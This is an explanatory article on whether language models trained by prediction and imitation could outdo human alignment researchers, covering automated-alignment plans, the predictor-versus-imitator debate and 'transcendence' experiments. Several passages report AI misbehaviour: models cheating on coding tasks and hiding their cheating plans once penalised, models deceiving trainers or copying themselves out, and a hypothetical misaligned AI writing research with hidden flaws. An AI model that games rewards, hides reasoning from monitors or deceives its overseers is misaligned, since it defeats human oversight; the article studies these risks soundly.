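# Can imitation and prediction training produce better alignment research than humans do?

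## What would it mean for a model to exceed human alignment researchers?

Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, and on checking that they do. Alignment concerns a system's aims, not its competence or its morals. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* (2026) points out that an aligned system could be too incompetent to finish the job, or could faithfully help a scammer run a phishing campaign.

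Alignment research is a small field. By the publication Transformer's count, about 100 people worked full-time on catastrophic risks from AI in 2018, and about 600 did in 2025. Far more people work on making AI systems faster, cheaper and more capable. Several AI developers therefore hope to hand much of alignment research to AI systems.

Those systems learn first from text that people wrote. Some researchers infer that this training should make a model about as good as the best human writers, and others expect it to surpass them. Weighing the two views requires some knowledge of what alignment research involves, how developers train models to do it, and what "better than humans" could mean.

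### What alignment researchers do

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith, a researcher now at the AI company Anthropic, divides the field into empirical and conceptual work. One of his examples of empirical work is an experiment by Baker and colleagues. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Models sometimes cheat on coding tasks, and the written reasoning sometimes contains the plan to cheat. Baker and colleagues tried to stop the cheating by penalising the model during training whenever such a plan appeared, but found that the penalty hid the cheating without removing it. The experiment follows a familiar procedure in which researchers choose a behaviour, change the training, then run the model again and count how often the behaviour occurs.

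Conceptual work addresses questions the count leaves open. Suppose a developer is about to train a much more capable model and hopes that reading its reasoning will expose any dangerous plan. Nobody can run the future model yet, so researchers have to argue about how much a weaker model's result on coding tasks shows about it. Carlsmith calls research conceptual when it lacks such a check, whatever kind of thinking produced it. Relativity doesn't qualify, though it was a huge conceptual advance, because physicists could test its predictions and verify its mathematics. The boundary also moves as models improve. Hypotheses about models that deceive their trainers were once pure theory, but some have become testable.

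Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, made a similar distinction in a 2023 interview with Filan, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*. He separated ordinary machine-learning engineering (implementing experiments, running them and looking at the results) from questions about direction, such as which experiments would improve human oversight of AI or what to do next after finishing a paper. He expected general progress in machine learning to automate the engineering and thought alignment teams should work on automating the rest.

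A second distinction, between crisp and fuzzy tasks, cuts across this one. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) takes it from a 2024 essay by Leike. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear success criteria that experts agree on, and fuzzy tasks don't. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, people can recognise a picture of a bus even though they can't write down exactly what makes it one. Bowkis and colleagues call a fuzzy task hard to supervise when human judgement of the output is systematically flawed, and they put much of the interpretation of alignment experiments in this category.

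Empirical work also involves fuzzy judgments. Someone who builds an automated test for bad behaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for and how to interpret ambiguous transcripts, and Bowkis and colleagues point out that these small judgments affect the larger ones. One source of fuzziness is specific to safety. In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026), Charlie Griffin of the UK's AI Security Institute suggests that part of what makes a task fuzzy may be the lack of safe feedback from outcomes. Researchers can find out whether training raises a model's test scores by trying it, but they can't safely give a powerful model an opportunity to do serious harm to find out whether it would take it.

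### Four kinds of training

Developers who want a model to find ways of making other models more honest, for example, could train it in four ways. Much of the dispute about the limits on such a model's ability depends on which of these methods produces that ability.

Next-token prediction comes first. Software cuts an enormous body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each position in the text the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and the training procedure charges it a penalty:

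loss = −log p(actual next token | all the tokens before it)

With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.69 if the model gave the actual token a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if it gave a probability of 0.01. The procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to lower the average penalty. The penalty depends only on which token came next, so an accurate report of an honesty experiment counts the same as a muddled one. A model that has had only this training is called a base model.

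Imitation training can use the same arithmetic as before, but its targets are the outputs or actions of chosen demonstrators. Developers might record how experts design and run honesty experiments, then train the model to do what the experts did in each situation. Carlsmith considers an extreme version, in which a model learns from so much of the output of one leading researcher, "Bob", that people would trust it to work at Bob's level even where they could not check the result. He regards it as very much an open question whether this could succeed, because the training data would include Bob's output but not his thoughts, and there may not be enough of that output.

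In process supervision, the model proposes a step, a judge approves or rejects it, and training makes approved steps more likely, whatever the final result. Leike gave Filan an example from mathematics, where OpenAI had collected human feedback on every step of a solution instead of checking only the answer. For research, he imagined a person looking at a proposed direction and asking whether it seemed better than any the person could have thought of. The model can get this feedback before the project is finished. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method behind the original ChatGPT, is closer to process supervision than to the fourth method because a person's approval sets the reward. As Leike explained in 2023 to Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, people compare several responses, and their preferences become the training signal.

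That fourth method is outcome-based reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, software scores the final result, and training makes whatever steps preceded a high score more likely. In the honesty project, the score might measure how rarely a second model makes false statements after the first model has modified it. Nobody has to approve or understand the steps, so training can reinforce a method that no demonstrator used. It can also reinforce reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the score's purpose.

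Current frontier models are trained with both next-token prediction and reinforcement learning. Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026) notes that in the years since 2022, next-token training kept improving while reinforcement learning "became a much bigger deal". No deployed frontier system is therefore a test of imitation alone. If one of them beats human researchers at something, the result does not show how much of the skill came from human text and how much from reinforcement learning.

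### Four senses of "exceed"

In the weakest sense, a model exceeds human researchers if it does more work per day at the same quality. Leike told Filan that he wanted to automate 99% or 99.9% of the tasks, so as to get 10, 100 or 1,000 times the research output. If machines take over a share *f* of the work, measured in researchers' time, and their own time is negligible, output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *f*), which is tenfold at 90%, a hundredfold at 99% and a thousandfold at 99.9%. But the share of tasks automated can differ from the share of time saved. If the last 1% of tasks takes up a fifth of a researcher's week, total output can grow at most fivefold, however fast the machines are. Judging what the results mean could plausibly be in that last 1%.

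The claim that a model is better than the average researcher is about quality, and it depends heavily on who the researchers are. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) used a comparison group of 28 people, each with at least a year of technical safety experience and a paper on the relevant problem. They were qualified, but the paper cautions that they may not be the strongest researchers, and that people at the leading AI companies may have more time, resources and incentive to develop good ideas.

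A model could also be better than the best researcher on one task. That would not be very surprising, because the abilities of AI systems are so uneven. When Leike spoke to Filan, language models already knew more facts than any person but were still poor at arithmetic. Doing well on one task is therefore weak evidence of doing well on another. Carlsmith sets a much higher bar, requiring AI labour to safely perform *all* the cognitive tasks of alignment research at or above the level of top human experts. He concedes that alignment researchers disagree about which existing work is good, which makes it unclear who decides what counts as the top level.

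In the strongest sense, a model would exceed human researchers if it judged better than the whole field which questions matter, what a body of experiments implies, and whether the evidence is good enough to act on. Whole fields sometimes get these judgements wrong. Bowkis and colleagues recall that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted a luminiferous aether, a medium supposed to carry light waves, until Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to abandon it. A model with better judgement than the field would have doubted the aether earlier, and for good reasons. But most of the experts assessing it would have thought it mistaken, so this kind of superiority is much harder to establish than a higher score.

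A model that produces many ideas could supply an excellent one even if its typical idea is mediocre, provided that somebody can pick it out. In 2022 Leike asked what the best of 100 alignment ideas from a future language model would look like, and then the best of 1,000,000. He thinks people can often pick out the good ideas, since he finds it much easier to tell whether an idea is promising than to come up with it.

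### The plan behind the question

Leike's remark about sampling ideas comes from an essay, *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022). In business, a minimal viable product is the simplest version of a product that is already useful. Leike's version is an AI system aligned and capable enough to speed up the research needed to align its more capable successors. He reasons that people may be unable to solve the whole alignment problem alone, but they do not have to if they can build a system that helps. Talent was the main bottleneck at the time, with more promising projects than people to pursue them. Automation would let an organisation turn computing power into progress.

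OpenAI adopted a version of this as company policy. In July 2023, *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, with 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured so far and a four-year deadline. Its goal was to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", which the company would then run at great scale to work on aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. Leike expected this automated researcher to first work out how to align the next version of itself, which would take on a harder problem, and so on, rather than tackle superintelligence directly. The team later collapsed, and Leike moved to Anthropic, where he leads the Alignment Science team. Transformer reports that he still aims for a model that is about as good as human researchers at alignment work and that those researchers would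 trust more than themselves to do it well.

Under this plan, a model with roughly human skill could still exceed its makers' output, because it would work faster and run in thousands of copies. Carlsmith expects that, with AI assistance, research at the level of top experts will be substantially easier to evaluate than research far beyond that level. A less capable system may also be safer. Leike told Filan that what matters is how a model's useful skills compare with its dangerous ones, such as lying coherently or copying itself out of its developer's computers. He was prepared to train an AI researcher on small tasks with feedback at each step, even if training on final results would make it more capable. A less capable chatbot might lose customers, but a model used for internal research doesn't have to compete in a market, and the alternative to it is hiring more people.

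Filan was not fully persuaded. He argued that a useful alignment researcher has to be creative, plan ahead and understand misalignment thoroughly, and that a system with all those abilities may already be dangerous. He asked what problems would be left for such a system to solve if its developers could already align it. Leike answered that the order in which models acquire skills is an empirical question, and that a system can do valuable work on small tasks without any long-run goals of its own. Leike's answer is more convincing for tasks like running an experiment than for choosing a research programme. Filan made roughly this point, and Leike replied that people could put the wider goals into the model's instructions and judge each suggestion it made.

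Others doubted the strategy as a whole. A commentary on the announcement, *OpenAI launches superalignment taskforce* (2023), welcomed the resources but questioned how the plan made the hard parts of the problem any easier. A friendlier reply to Leike's essay, on the Alignment Forum's page for *A minimal viable product for alignment*, rated getting good research out of early AI systems as about as important as doing the research oneself, but warned that delegation could fail in many ways. Leike himself warned that a system that can do alignment research is probably close to one that speeds up AI development in general, and that the latter might arrive first.

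Carlsmith argues for trying to build a safe AI researcher at top human level anyway, because it should be no harder to build than a safe superintelligence. If people could build a safe superintelligence unaided, they could also build the researcher, and then have its help with the rest. But he allows that no amount of work at top human level may be enough, even if many copies of the researcher do it and each generation of systems helps build the next. In that case, the copies could still gather evidence of the danger, but Carlsmith thinks developers would have to refrain from building superintelligence or look for ways to enhance human researchers instead.

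## Does learning to predict human text stop at human skill?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that a model that learns from human writing need not level off at about the ability of the writers. GPT is OpenAI's name for its language models, but the argument applies to any model that learns by next-token prediction. Many people expect such a model to stop at the writers' level, and some experts have agreed. A commenter on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, reported hearing from skilled Google engineers that even huge networks "have to cap out at human-level intelligence" because the internet is at that level. If the engineers are right, a base model could at best match the papers it learned from, and better alignment research would have to come from another kind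 of training.

### Writing a text and predicting it

Yudkowsky argues that predicting a text can take more intelligence than writing it. One of his examples is a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. A line might read "8633, 89, 97". The writer picked 89 and 97 and multiplied them, which takes a minute on paper. A model reads from left to right, so it has to predict 89 when it has seen only 8633. It could try the primes in order, but 89 is the 24th. If the primes have several hundred digits each, a computer can still multiply them instantly, but nobody has published a practical way for an ordinary computer to recover them from the product. Yudkowsky did not expect any GPT to manage that.

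The list is artificial, but Yudkowsky thinks a lot of ordinary writing resembles it, including the results sections of scientific papers. Suppose researchers spend two weeks training a detector for when a language model is lying, then copy its accuracy, 73.4%, from a log file into their paper. Copying the figure takes no skill, but a model given only the methods section has to predict it. Doing that well requires knowing what similar detectors achieve, whether there was enough training data, and whether the test was easier than it looked. The researchers probably couldn't have predicted the figure themselves, which is why they ran the experiment.

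A newsletter essay from mid-2026, *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, gives a medical example that it credits to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Doctors write case histories of a new disease that they don't understand. One records that a patient who farms bats came in with a cough and later developed a fever. A weak model can guess "fever" because the word often appears near "cough". To predict accurately how the disease progresses in many such patients, a model would need something closer to a theory of the disease, which none of the doctors had. The model is limited much more by how much information the records contain about the disease than by how well the doctors understand it.

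Tom Shlomi, replying to Yudkowsky on the EA Forum, attributed the effect to the order in which people write things down. Texts often give the outcome before the details. If they always described events in causal order, he argued, a predictor could do no better than the process that produced them. In the list of primes, putting the factors before the product would turn a very hard prediction into a multiplication.

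### What the loss rewards

The mathematics of the training loss makes the argument more precise. Let *p*(*x*|*c*) be the probability that token *x* really follows the context *c*, and *q*(*x*|*c*) the probability that the model assigns to it. The penalty for a single token is −log *q*, so the average penalty in that context is

expected loss = −Σ *p*(*x*|*c*) log *q*(*x*|*c*)

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens. Since −log *q* equals −log *p* + log(*p*/*q*), this splits into two parts:

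expected loss = −Σ *p* log *p* + Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*)

The first part is the entropy of the text, which measures how unpredictable the next token is even to someone who knows the true probabilities. No model can reduce it. The second part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from the text, which is the extra loss that arises because the model's probabilities differ from the true ones. It is never negative, and it is zero only when *q* equals *p*. The best possible model therefore reproduces the true conditional distribution, which is the probability of each continuation given what came before.

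In the list of primes, the entropy is essentially zero if the smaller factor always comes first, because the product determines the factors. A model that cannot factor, and spreads its probability evenly over the first 24 primes, has a loss of log 24, or about 3.2, all of it divergence. For the accuracy figure, it is less clear how much of the loss is divergence. A model that cannot predict the result at all might spread its probability evenly over the thousand values from 0.1% to 100.0%, for a loss of log 1,000, or about 6.9. If it could predict the experiment well enough to narrow the result correctly to ten equally likely values, its loss would be about 2.3. It might be unable to do any better, because the result also depends on chance details that the paper doesn't report, such as the order of the training examples.

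The formula has no term for the ability of the people who wrote the text. A model that predicted experimental results exactly as well as the best human forecaster would still have some divergence if the text contained clues that the forecaster had missed, and using those clues would lower the loss. In this sense human skill doesn't cap the task, although a model can't predict what the text gives no clue to.

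But the formula describes the optimum without showing that training reaches it. One obstacle is that the model never sees the true distribution. *When Is Next-Token Prediction Useful?* (2026) points out that the model sees only the continuations people happened to write, which also depended on facts, goals and circumstances outside the text. Only one paper may ever have had that exact methods section, so the model could lower its training loss either by learning general facts about lie detectors or by memorising 73.4%, which would teach it nothing about the next experiment.

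A second obstacle is that a model has limited computation for each token. Yudkowsky observes that people spend hours or days on some texts, while GPT-4 had to predict each word in perhaps 200 serial steps. He used this to show how demanding the task is, but it is equally a reason to expect a real model to fall well short of optimal prediction, at least on tokens that took the author a long time to work out.

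The way training presents text may also limit what the model learns. When the model predicts a token, it sees the real earlier tokens, including any it would have got wrong. In the line of primes, it sees 8633 and 89 before it predicts 97, so it can get the last number right by division without learning to factor. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) describes failures that it attributes to next-token prediction itself rather than to the Transformer, the network design behind most current language models. If that diagnosis is right, a better network design wouldn't necessarily fix them.

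Replying to Yudkowsky on the EA Forum, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano used a variant of rock-paper-scissors to illustrate the difference between a task's difficulty and a model's ability. Each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted with RSA, a standard method that is secure because large numbers are hard to factor. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem. But a player can win a third of its games by guessing at random. A task's difficulty is therefore little evidence of the ability of a model that performs it badly, and Christiano thought GPT was nowhere near the best possible performance on its task.

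### What the critics accepted

In the longest reply on the EA Forum, Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, fully agreed that predicting internet text is not limited to human intelligence. He disagreed with the conclusions at the end of the post, where Yudkowsky called it "naked mathematical truth" that GPT's task is harder than being a human, and inferred that it would be surprising if GPTs ended up thinking as humans do.

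Kulveit thought the comparison was wrong. Part of what a brain does is predict the signals from its own senses, and a brain that did this without limit would have to understand everything in the observable universe. For example, a friend of his who worked on Large Hadron Collider data for the paper on the detection of the Higgs particle had to model the aggregate output of enormous numbers of particle collisions. In the limit, Kulveit argued, the brain's task and GPT's are about equally general and equally hard. They differ in the data they receive, how they are built and the resources they have. A system with limited resources will use them where they reduce its errors most, and that may or may not lead it to think as people do.

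Kulveit applied the same reasoning to Yudkowsky's most extreme example, a mind that hears someone make up nonsense words and assigns a 20% probability to the next one. He replied that a mind with any realistic limits wouldn't bother. People would like to predict winning lottery numbers, and some try, but this tells us very little about human abilities.

In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Scott Alexander distinguishes the process that shaped a mind from what the mind does. Evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, but someone doing arithmetic is not thinking about either. Similarly, training on next-token prediction may produce internal machinery that looks nothing like guessing which words tend to go together. He cites a finding by Anthropic researchers that the company's model Claude, when predicting the end of a line of text, tracks its position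 in the line with curved structures in a six-dimensional space. Alexander's argument is a good answer to people who think a "mere" next-token predictor can't reason, but it does not show how good the reasoning will get.

Reviewers on the forum LessWrong were later divided over *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. One complained that the title is a claim about what GPTs are, while the text supports only a claim about what they are trained to do. The reviewer accepted the narrower claim, which Yudkowsky had defended in the comments, that being human is not enough to solve GPT's task. But the reviewer called the question of a pure text predictor "academic in 2024", because developers had added synthetic data, human feedback and other kinds of training. That is a fair description of commercial models, but the question still matters for deciding how much of a model's research ability could come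 from the prediction stage and how much has to come from later stages.

In his main reply, Christiano agreed that GPT is a predictor and would become much smarter than people in the limit. He asked whether a model does its most useful thinking *in order to* predict what a person would write, or *via* predicting it. He suggested comparing a model's direct prediction of how a news story will turn out with its prediction of the words of a person reasoning through the same question step by step. If the second gives better answers, a significant part of the model's ability consists of copying useful steps of human thought, which work for the model for the same reason they work for people.

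Christiano thought direct prediction and copying human reasoning each had advantages. Direct prediction can draw on tacit knowledge about news stories that people lack, but copying human reasoning seemed to him the most useful way to apply models to most economically valuable work. A perfect predictor would gain almost nothing from the human steps, but he expected AI to transform the world long before anyone built one.

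This is the most important reply for alignment research. A model that does its best research by reproducing human reasoning may be limited by human methods, even though its training task has no such limit.

### The 2022 comparison with people

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, compared people with models on the training task itself. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) argues that comparing them at writing or coding is not quite fair, because the loss rewards only next-token prediction. It reports two experiments on OpenWebText, a collection of ordinary web pages, using two measures. Top-1 accuracy is how often the top guess is correct. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so a loss of 0.69 gives a perplexity of 2, which is like choosing between two equally likely tokens, and a loss of 4.6 gives about 100.

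People did consistently worse on both measures than even small models such as GPT-2-large and GPT-Neo-1.3B. These models could not have written a publishable research paper. A model trained to predict human text can therefore beat humans at predicting it, but this implies little about its ability to do research.

A comment by Ward A on the EA Forum helps explain the gap. The loss counts every token equally, while people care about very few of them. In a sentence that begins "It was a rainy day in Nairobi, the capital of", the only thing a person finds interesting to predict is the name of the country. The model also gets credit for predicting "capital" after "the", and for thousands of similar choices that nobody would think to test. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* adds that the models may have beaten people partly because they store more general knowledge, and that a good next-token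 predictor may still be poor at planning.

Models have improved a great deal since 2022. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* illustrates this with a question about how many faces each half of a cube has after the cube is cut in two. One of Meta's older Llama models answered three, while a modern model answers correctly that each half has six, assuming a straight cut parallel to a face. But much of the improvement since 2022 may come from reinforcement learning.

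### What a predictor represents and what it writes

Even a predictor that understood alignment better than any researcher might not write better alignment papers. Yudkowsky compares such a predictor to an actress who knows someone so well that she can foresee that person's mistakes. She makes the same mistakes when she plays the part, but she is less error-prone herself.

In the experiment by Baker and colleagues, penalising a model for writing down plans to cheat hid the cheating without removing it. Suppose many papers report similar drops in visible cheating, and 60% wrongly conclude that the model has stopped cheating, while 40% correctly conclude that it has learned to hide its plans. A language model that gives the two conclusions probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 has an expected loss of 0.67, which is the entropy. One that gives the correct conclusion a probability of 0.99 has an expected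 loss of 2.77. Training therefore favours the first language model, even though the second is right about the experiments.

An ideal predictor that samples from its probabilities will repeat the mistake 60% of the time. If the user sets it to always choose the most likely conclusion, it will repeat the mistake every time. Choosing the most common answer can remove scattered individual errors, but it makes errors that most experts share more frequent.

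The predictor may still represent the truth internally. The same training text might include a follow-up study that finds the hidden cheating, and the model would need to represent what really happened to predict that study's results. Representing the truth could also help it predict which authors will make mistakes. Kulveit was less sure that a model would predict errors this way. He thought the simplest way to predict a systematic error would often be to emulate the process that produced it, and that random errors are about as predictable as lottery numbers. A model that emulates the error may have no separate representation of the right answer to extract. The text a model produces doesn't show whether it has one.

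In *Goal oriented cognition in “a single forward pass”*, the LessWrong user dxu asks whether a model that learns from human data would reach human-level intelligence internally before its output began to match human writing. Another user, habryka, strongly predicts that it would develop many vastly superhuman abilities, and mentions memorised facts, next-token prediction and the speed of writing code. The discussion also gives a reason for the output to lag behind. People have had feedback on their thinking over long stretches of work, so they have learned to avoid things that would throw them off course. A model that meets one of these things may be thrown off course every time. This weakness could matter more in research, which takes long stretches of work, than in a short answer.

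### Asking for research that nobody has written

A predictor's output depends on what it infers about the author, and a prompt can change that inference. In the earlier example, authors make the error 60% of the time. That could be because half of them are careful and make it 25% of the time, while the other half are careless and make it 95% of the time. With no clue about the author, the ideal predictor gets the conclusion right 40% of the time. If the text so far shows that the author is careful, it gets the conclusion right 75% of the time. The model improves without learning anything new, because the prompt changes which kind of author it predicts.

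This idea is central to the "simulator" view, which the pseudonymous writer Janus put forward in 2022. On this view, a model like GPT learns rules for how text unfolds, much like the laws of physics for how events unfold. A prompt sets up a situation, and the model continues it by those rules. The characters in the text may be clever or foolish, and may have goals that the model doesn't have. A strong model can simulate a weak thinker, so a poor answer may reflect the character and not the model's limits. Janus also argued that a model could surpass the best author in its training data, since it could learn from patterns across all the texts.

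Yudkowsky's post ends by rejecting the word "simulator" as well as "imitator". He doubted that a model first learns to be anyone and then easily works out whom to be, because identifying exactly who is writing can be the harder part. Christiano agreed that this two-step picture is probably a bad description of how GPT thinks, though he believed that much of its ability comes from copying human thought. The disagreement matters little for prompting, because both views imply that the output depends on the author and situation the text suggests.

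Chess offers a simple test of how far such prompting could go. A commenter called titotal doubted that a future GPT trained only on human games could ever match Stockfish, a chess program built to win, because the GPT would mostly be modelling how a player like Magnus Carlsen would move, and Carlsen loses to Stockfish. Shlomi replied that if the training text names the winner before it lists the moves, a user could write that White wins and ask for the game. A good enough predictor would then produce moves that make a win likely. Titotal conceded that this approach might beat the best human, but thought it would still be pattern-matching on human games and far less efficient than training a program to win.

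Evan Hubinger and colleagues explored the same approach for alignment research in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023). In the simplest version, a user gives a predictor the opening of a document whose likely continuation would be useful, such as the title page and abstract of an outstanding alignment paper that nobody has written yet. The predictor only has to predict what such a paper would contain, which it can do without wanting to solve alignment or anything else. This works best with a base model, because a chatbot has had further training and no longer simply continues documents.

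The difficulty is that the predictor also has to infer who wrote the paper. If the prompt implies research far better than people produce, the likeliest author may be an AI system. Invented numbers show how quickly this can happen. Say that 99% of papers with a certain kind of title page have human authors and 1% have AI authors, and that one human paper in 10,000 reaches the quality that the prompt describes, against one AI paper in ten. The two probabilities are then

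human author and this quality: 0.99 × 0.0001 = 0.000099

AI author and this quality: 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001

so the chance that an AI wrote the paper is 0.001 / 0.001099, or about 91%. With a more modest request, for a quality that one human paper in ten and half of the AI papers reach, the chance of an AI author falls to about 5%.

An AI author may be misaligned. If it were trying to mislead its readers, it could write a convincing paper with a hidden flaw, and an accurate predictor would reproduce the flaw. The predictor would then give dangerous advice without having dangerous aims of its own. The user might not notice, because they asked for work that people can't easily check.

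The problem is likely to grow as AI systems write more of the world's text. In *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs*, Kulveit and Hadshar (2023) imagined GPT as a listener in a cave who learns about the world only from other people's conversations, and who over time hears more conversations that GPT itself wrote. In the example above, raising the share of AI authors from 1% to 10% raises the chance that an AI wrote the outstanding paper from 91% to about 99%.

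As one remedy, Hubinger and colleagues considered describing a world in which advanced AI is unlikely, so that human authors become the better explanation for the text. A prompt might describe a large institute of excellent researchers who had many more years to work on alignment. The predictor would then be imitating people, so a human limit would return, but it would be the limit of what people could do with much more time, which may be far above anything the field has produced.

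Even then, it may be a mistake to ask for a finished paper. Janus warned that a model with limited power should not try to produce the solution to a hard problem in the order a future article would present it. Human authors reach their results through false starts, calculations and experiments, most of which never appear in the paper. A predictor that goes straight to the polished text has to do that work within the few steps it has for each token, or it will write something that only looks like a solution. Janus therefore favoured prompts that make the model simulate the search for an answer. This approach again depends on how well the model has learned to reproduce the way people think.

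## How can a model that copies experts outperform them, and where does copying run out?

Even if much of a language model's ability comes from copying human reasoning, as Christiano believed, the people it copies don't necessarily set the limit on its research. A model copies many people at once, and the combination can be better than any one of them. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) worked out when this happens in a simplified setting, then produced the effect in chess.

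### Averages and majority votes

In the simplified setting, several experts answer questions and a model learns to predict their answers. Every answer earns some reward. The model achieves "transcendence" if its average reward on the test questions is higher than that of the best expert:

*R*(model) > max *R*(expert *i*)

Suppose a model has unlimited data and can represent any pattern in it, and each expert is equally likely to have answered any given question. If the model minimises its loss, it will reproduce the average of the experts' probabilities. For example, three researchers might choose between two explanations of each experiment, with a 90%, 70% and 50% chance of picking the right one every time. A model that samples from its predictions will then pick the right one 70% of the time. An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so a model that samples this way never beats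 the best expert in this setting.

The user can change this result by adjusting the temperature, a setting for sampling from the finished model. Temperature sampling usually raises every probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales them to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. In the example, a temperature of 0.5 turns 70% and 30% into about 84% and 16%. At 0.1, the model picks the right explanation more than 99.9% of the time, compared with 90% for the best researcher.

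Lowering the temperature thus amounts to taking a majority vote among the experts. Zhang and colleagues prove that a model at a low enough temperature outperforms the best expert exactly when always choosing the most probable answer would. This happens, for example, when the model copies a single expert who knows the right answers but sometimes picks at random. The right answer is still the most common one, so a low temperature removes the random errors.

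Another case is a group of specialists who each know one part of a subject and guess elsewhere. With five specialists, five equal parts and ten possible answers to each question, each specialist is right 28% of the time overall. On any question, the model assigns 28% probability to the right answer and 8% to each of the nine wrong ones. At a low temperature, it is right every time.

### The chess experiment

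Zhang and colleagues trained small transformers on games from the chess website Lichess, drawing on about a billion games from 2023. They gave each model only games by players rated below 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models saw the moves and results, but not the board, the rules or the players' ratings. Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish set to three different strengths, and lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

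At a temperature of 0.001, where play is almost deterministic, the models that learned from players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. By the usual rating formula, a player rated 1500 scores about 95% of the points against one rated 1000. The model that learned from players rated up to 1500 did not outperform those players.

The explanation for the two successes is that a weak player often plays reasonably until one bad blunder at a key moment. If different players blunder in different ways, no single blunder is the most common move, so the vote avoids them all. Consistent with this, lowering the temperature raised Stockfish's estimate of the model's chance of winning by only about two percentage points in the average position, but by more than five in some. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 23% to 30%.

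Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model failed at 1500 because the players it copied were too alike. Random mistakes may explain the gap between players rated 1000 and 1500, but not the gap between 1500 and 2000. They also measured less variety in the moves as the rating limit rose. Their explanation is plausible, but three models can't establish it, and their measure of variety leaves out most middlegame positions because they occur only once. The two successful models also ended up near 1500, so part of the obstacle might be that a small network playing without a board can't get much stronger.

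The result is relevant to titotal's doubt that a model trained only on human games could match Stockfish. These models were rated up to 500 points above the players whose games they learned from, but they were still slightly weaker than Stockfish at the lowest strength tested, rated about 1550. Zhang and colleagues add that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions that a human expert could not devise.

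### Independent and shared errors

A majority vote helps only if the voters make different mistakes. Suppose five alignment researchers each judge whether a model has stopped cheating or has learned to hide it, and each is wrong 30% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when at least three of them are:

10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.163

so the vote cuts the error rate from 30% to about 16%. With 25 such researchers it falls to about 2%. But if all of them rely on the same mistaken assumption, they are wrong on the same occasions, and the majority errs 30% of the time however many people vote.

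Most real groups fall in between. Suppose a shared assumption misleads all five researchers in 20% of cases, and in the other cases each errs independently 12.5% of the time. Each researcher is still wrong 30% of the time. The majority is wrong about 21% of the time, and adding more researchers can't bring this below 20%. The same limit applies to a model that learns from their papers and runs at a low temperature.

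The number of possible answers matters too. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this first way of surpassing experts "skill denoising" in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. To test it, they built an invented world by taking the structure of a real network of facts, such as which person held which job, and replacing the names with fictional ones so that no model could already know the facts. Each simulated expert held a mixture of true and false beliefs about this world and wrote short paragraphs about them. The researchers then trained GPT-2 on the paragraphs and asked it to complete the facts.

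With 100 experts who each had only 20% of the facts right, the model got more than 80% right. At a temperature of 1, it did about as well as a single expert. Most of the experts were wrong about a typical fact, but their wrong answers were spread over many names, while those who were right all gave the same name. On a yes-or-no question, all the wrong answers are the same, so if a hundred people were each right 20% of the time, the majority would almost always be wrong. Some of the most important questions in alignment are yes-or-no questions, such as whether a given model is safe to release.

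### Selecting and combining expertise

Abreu and colleagues describe two more ways a model can surpass experts, and neither requires the experts to make independent errors. In skill selection, the model learns each subject mainly from the experts who know it. For example, a chatbot can discuss both cryptography and international law partly because cryptographers and lawyers write most of the text about their own fields.

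For two experts *a* and *b*, Abreu and colleagues derive a condition that has to hold if the model is to beat both:

average of (reward of *a* − reward of *b*) × (share of *a* − share of *b*) > 0

where the average runs over the test questions, and an expert's share is the probability that the text on a question came from that expert. In other words, whoever is better at a question must tend to write more about it.

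Whether a model gives the right answer can depend heavily on how closely people's willingness to write tracks their accuracy. In an invented example, one specialist is right about a fact with probability 0.9. Ten other people are each right with probability 0.05 and share one popular misconception when they are wrong. If everyone writes about the fact with a probability equal to their own accuracy, about 60% of the statements are correct, and a model trained on them and sampled at low temperature gives the right answer. If everyone is a little less disciplined, so that the specialist writes with probability 0.92 and each of the others with probability 0.24, only about 29% of the statements are correct, and the model repeats the misconception.

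In the experiment, each expert knew either 1% or 10% of the facts, and Abreu and colleagues varied how closely the experts kept to what they knew. With enough experts, the model became almost perfectly accurate, and it was more accurate the more closely the experts kept to what they knew.

Skill generalisation covers questions that no expert can answer alone. One expert might know that a person works at a certain institute and another that the institute is in a certain city, but neither knows which city the person works in. Abreu and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model on single facts and on 80,000 two-step facts that each lay within one expert's knowledge. The model completed single facts almost perfectly. On two-step facts that combined different experts' knowledge, it scored 34%, compared with 20% for guessing based on which names tend to appear together.

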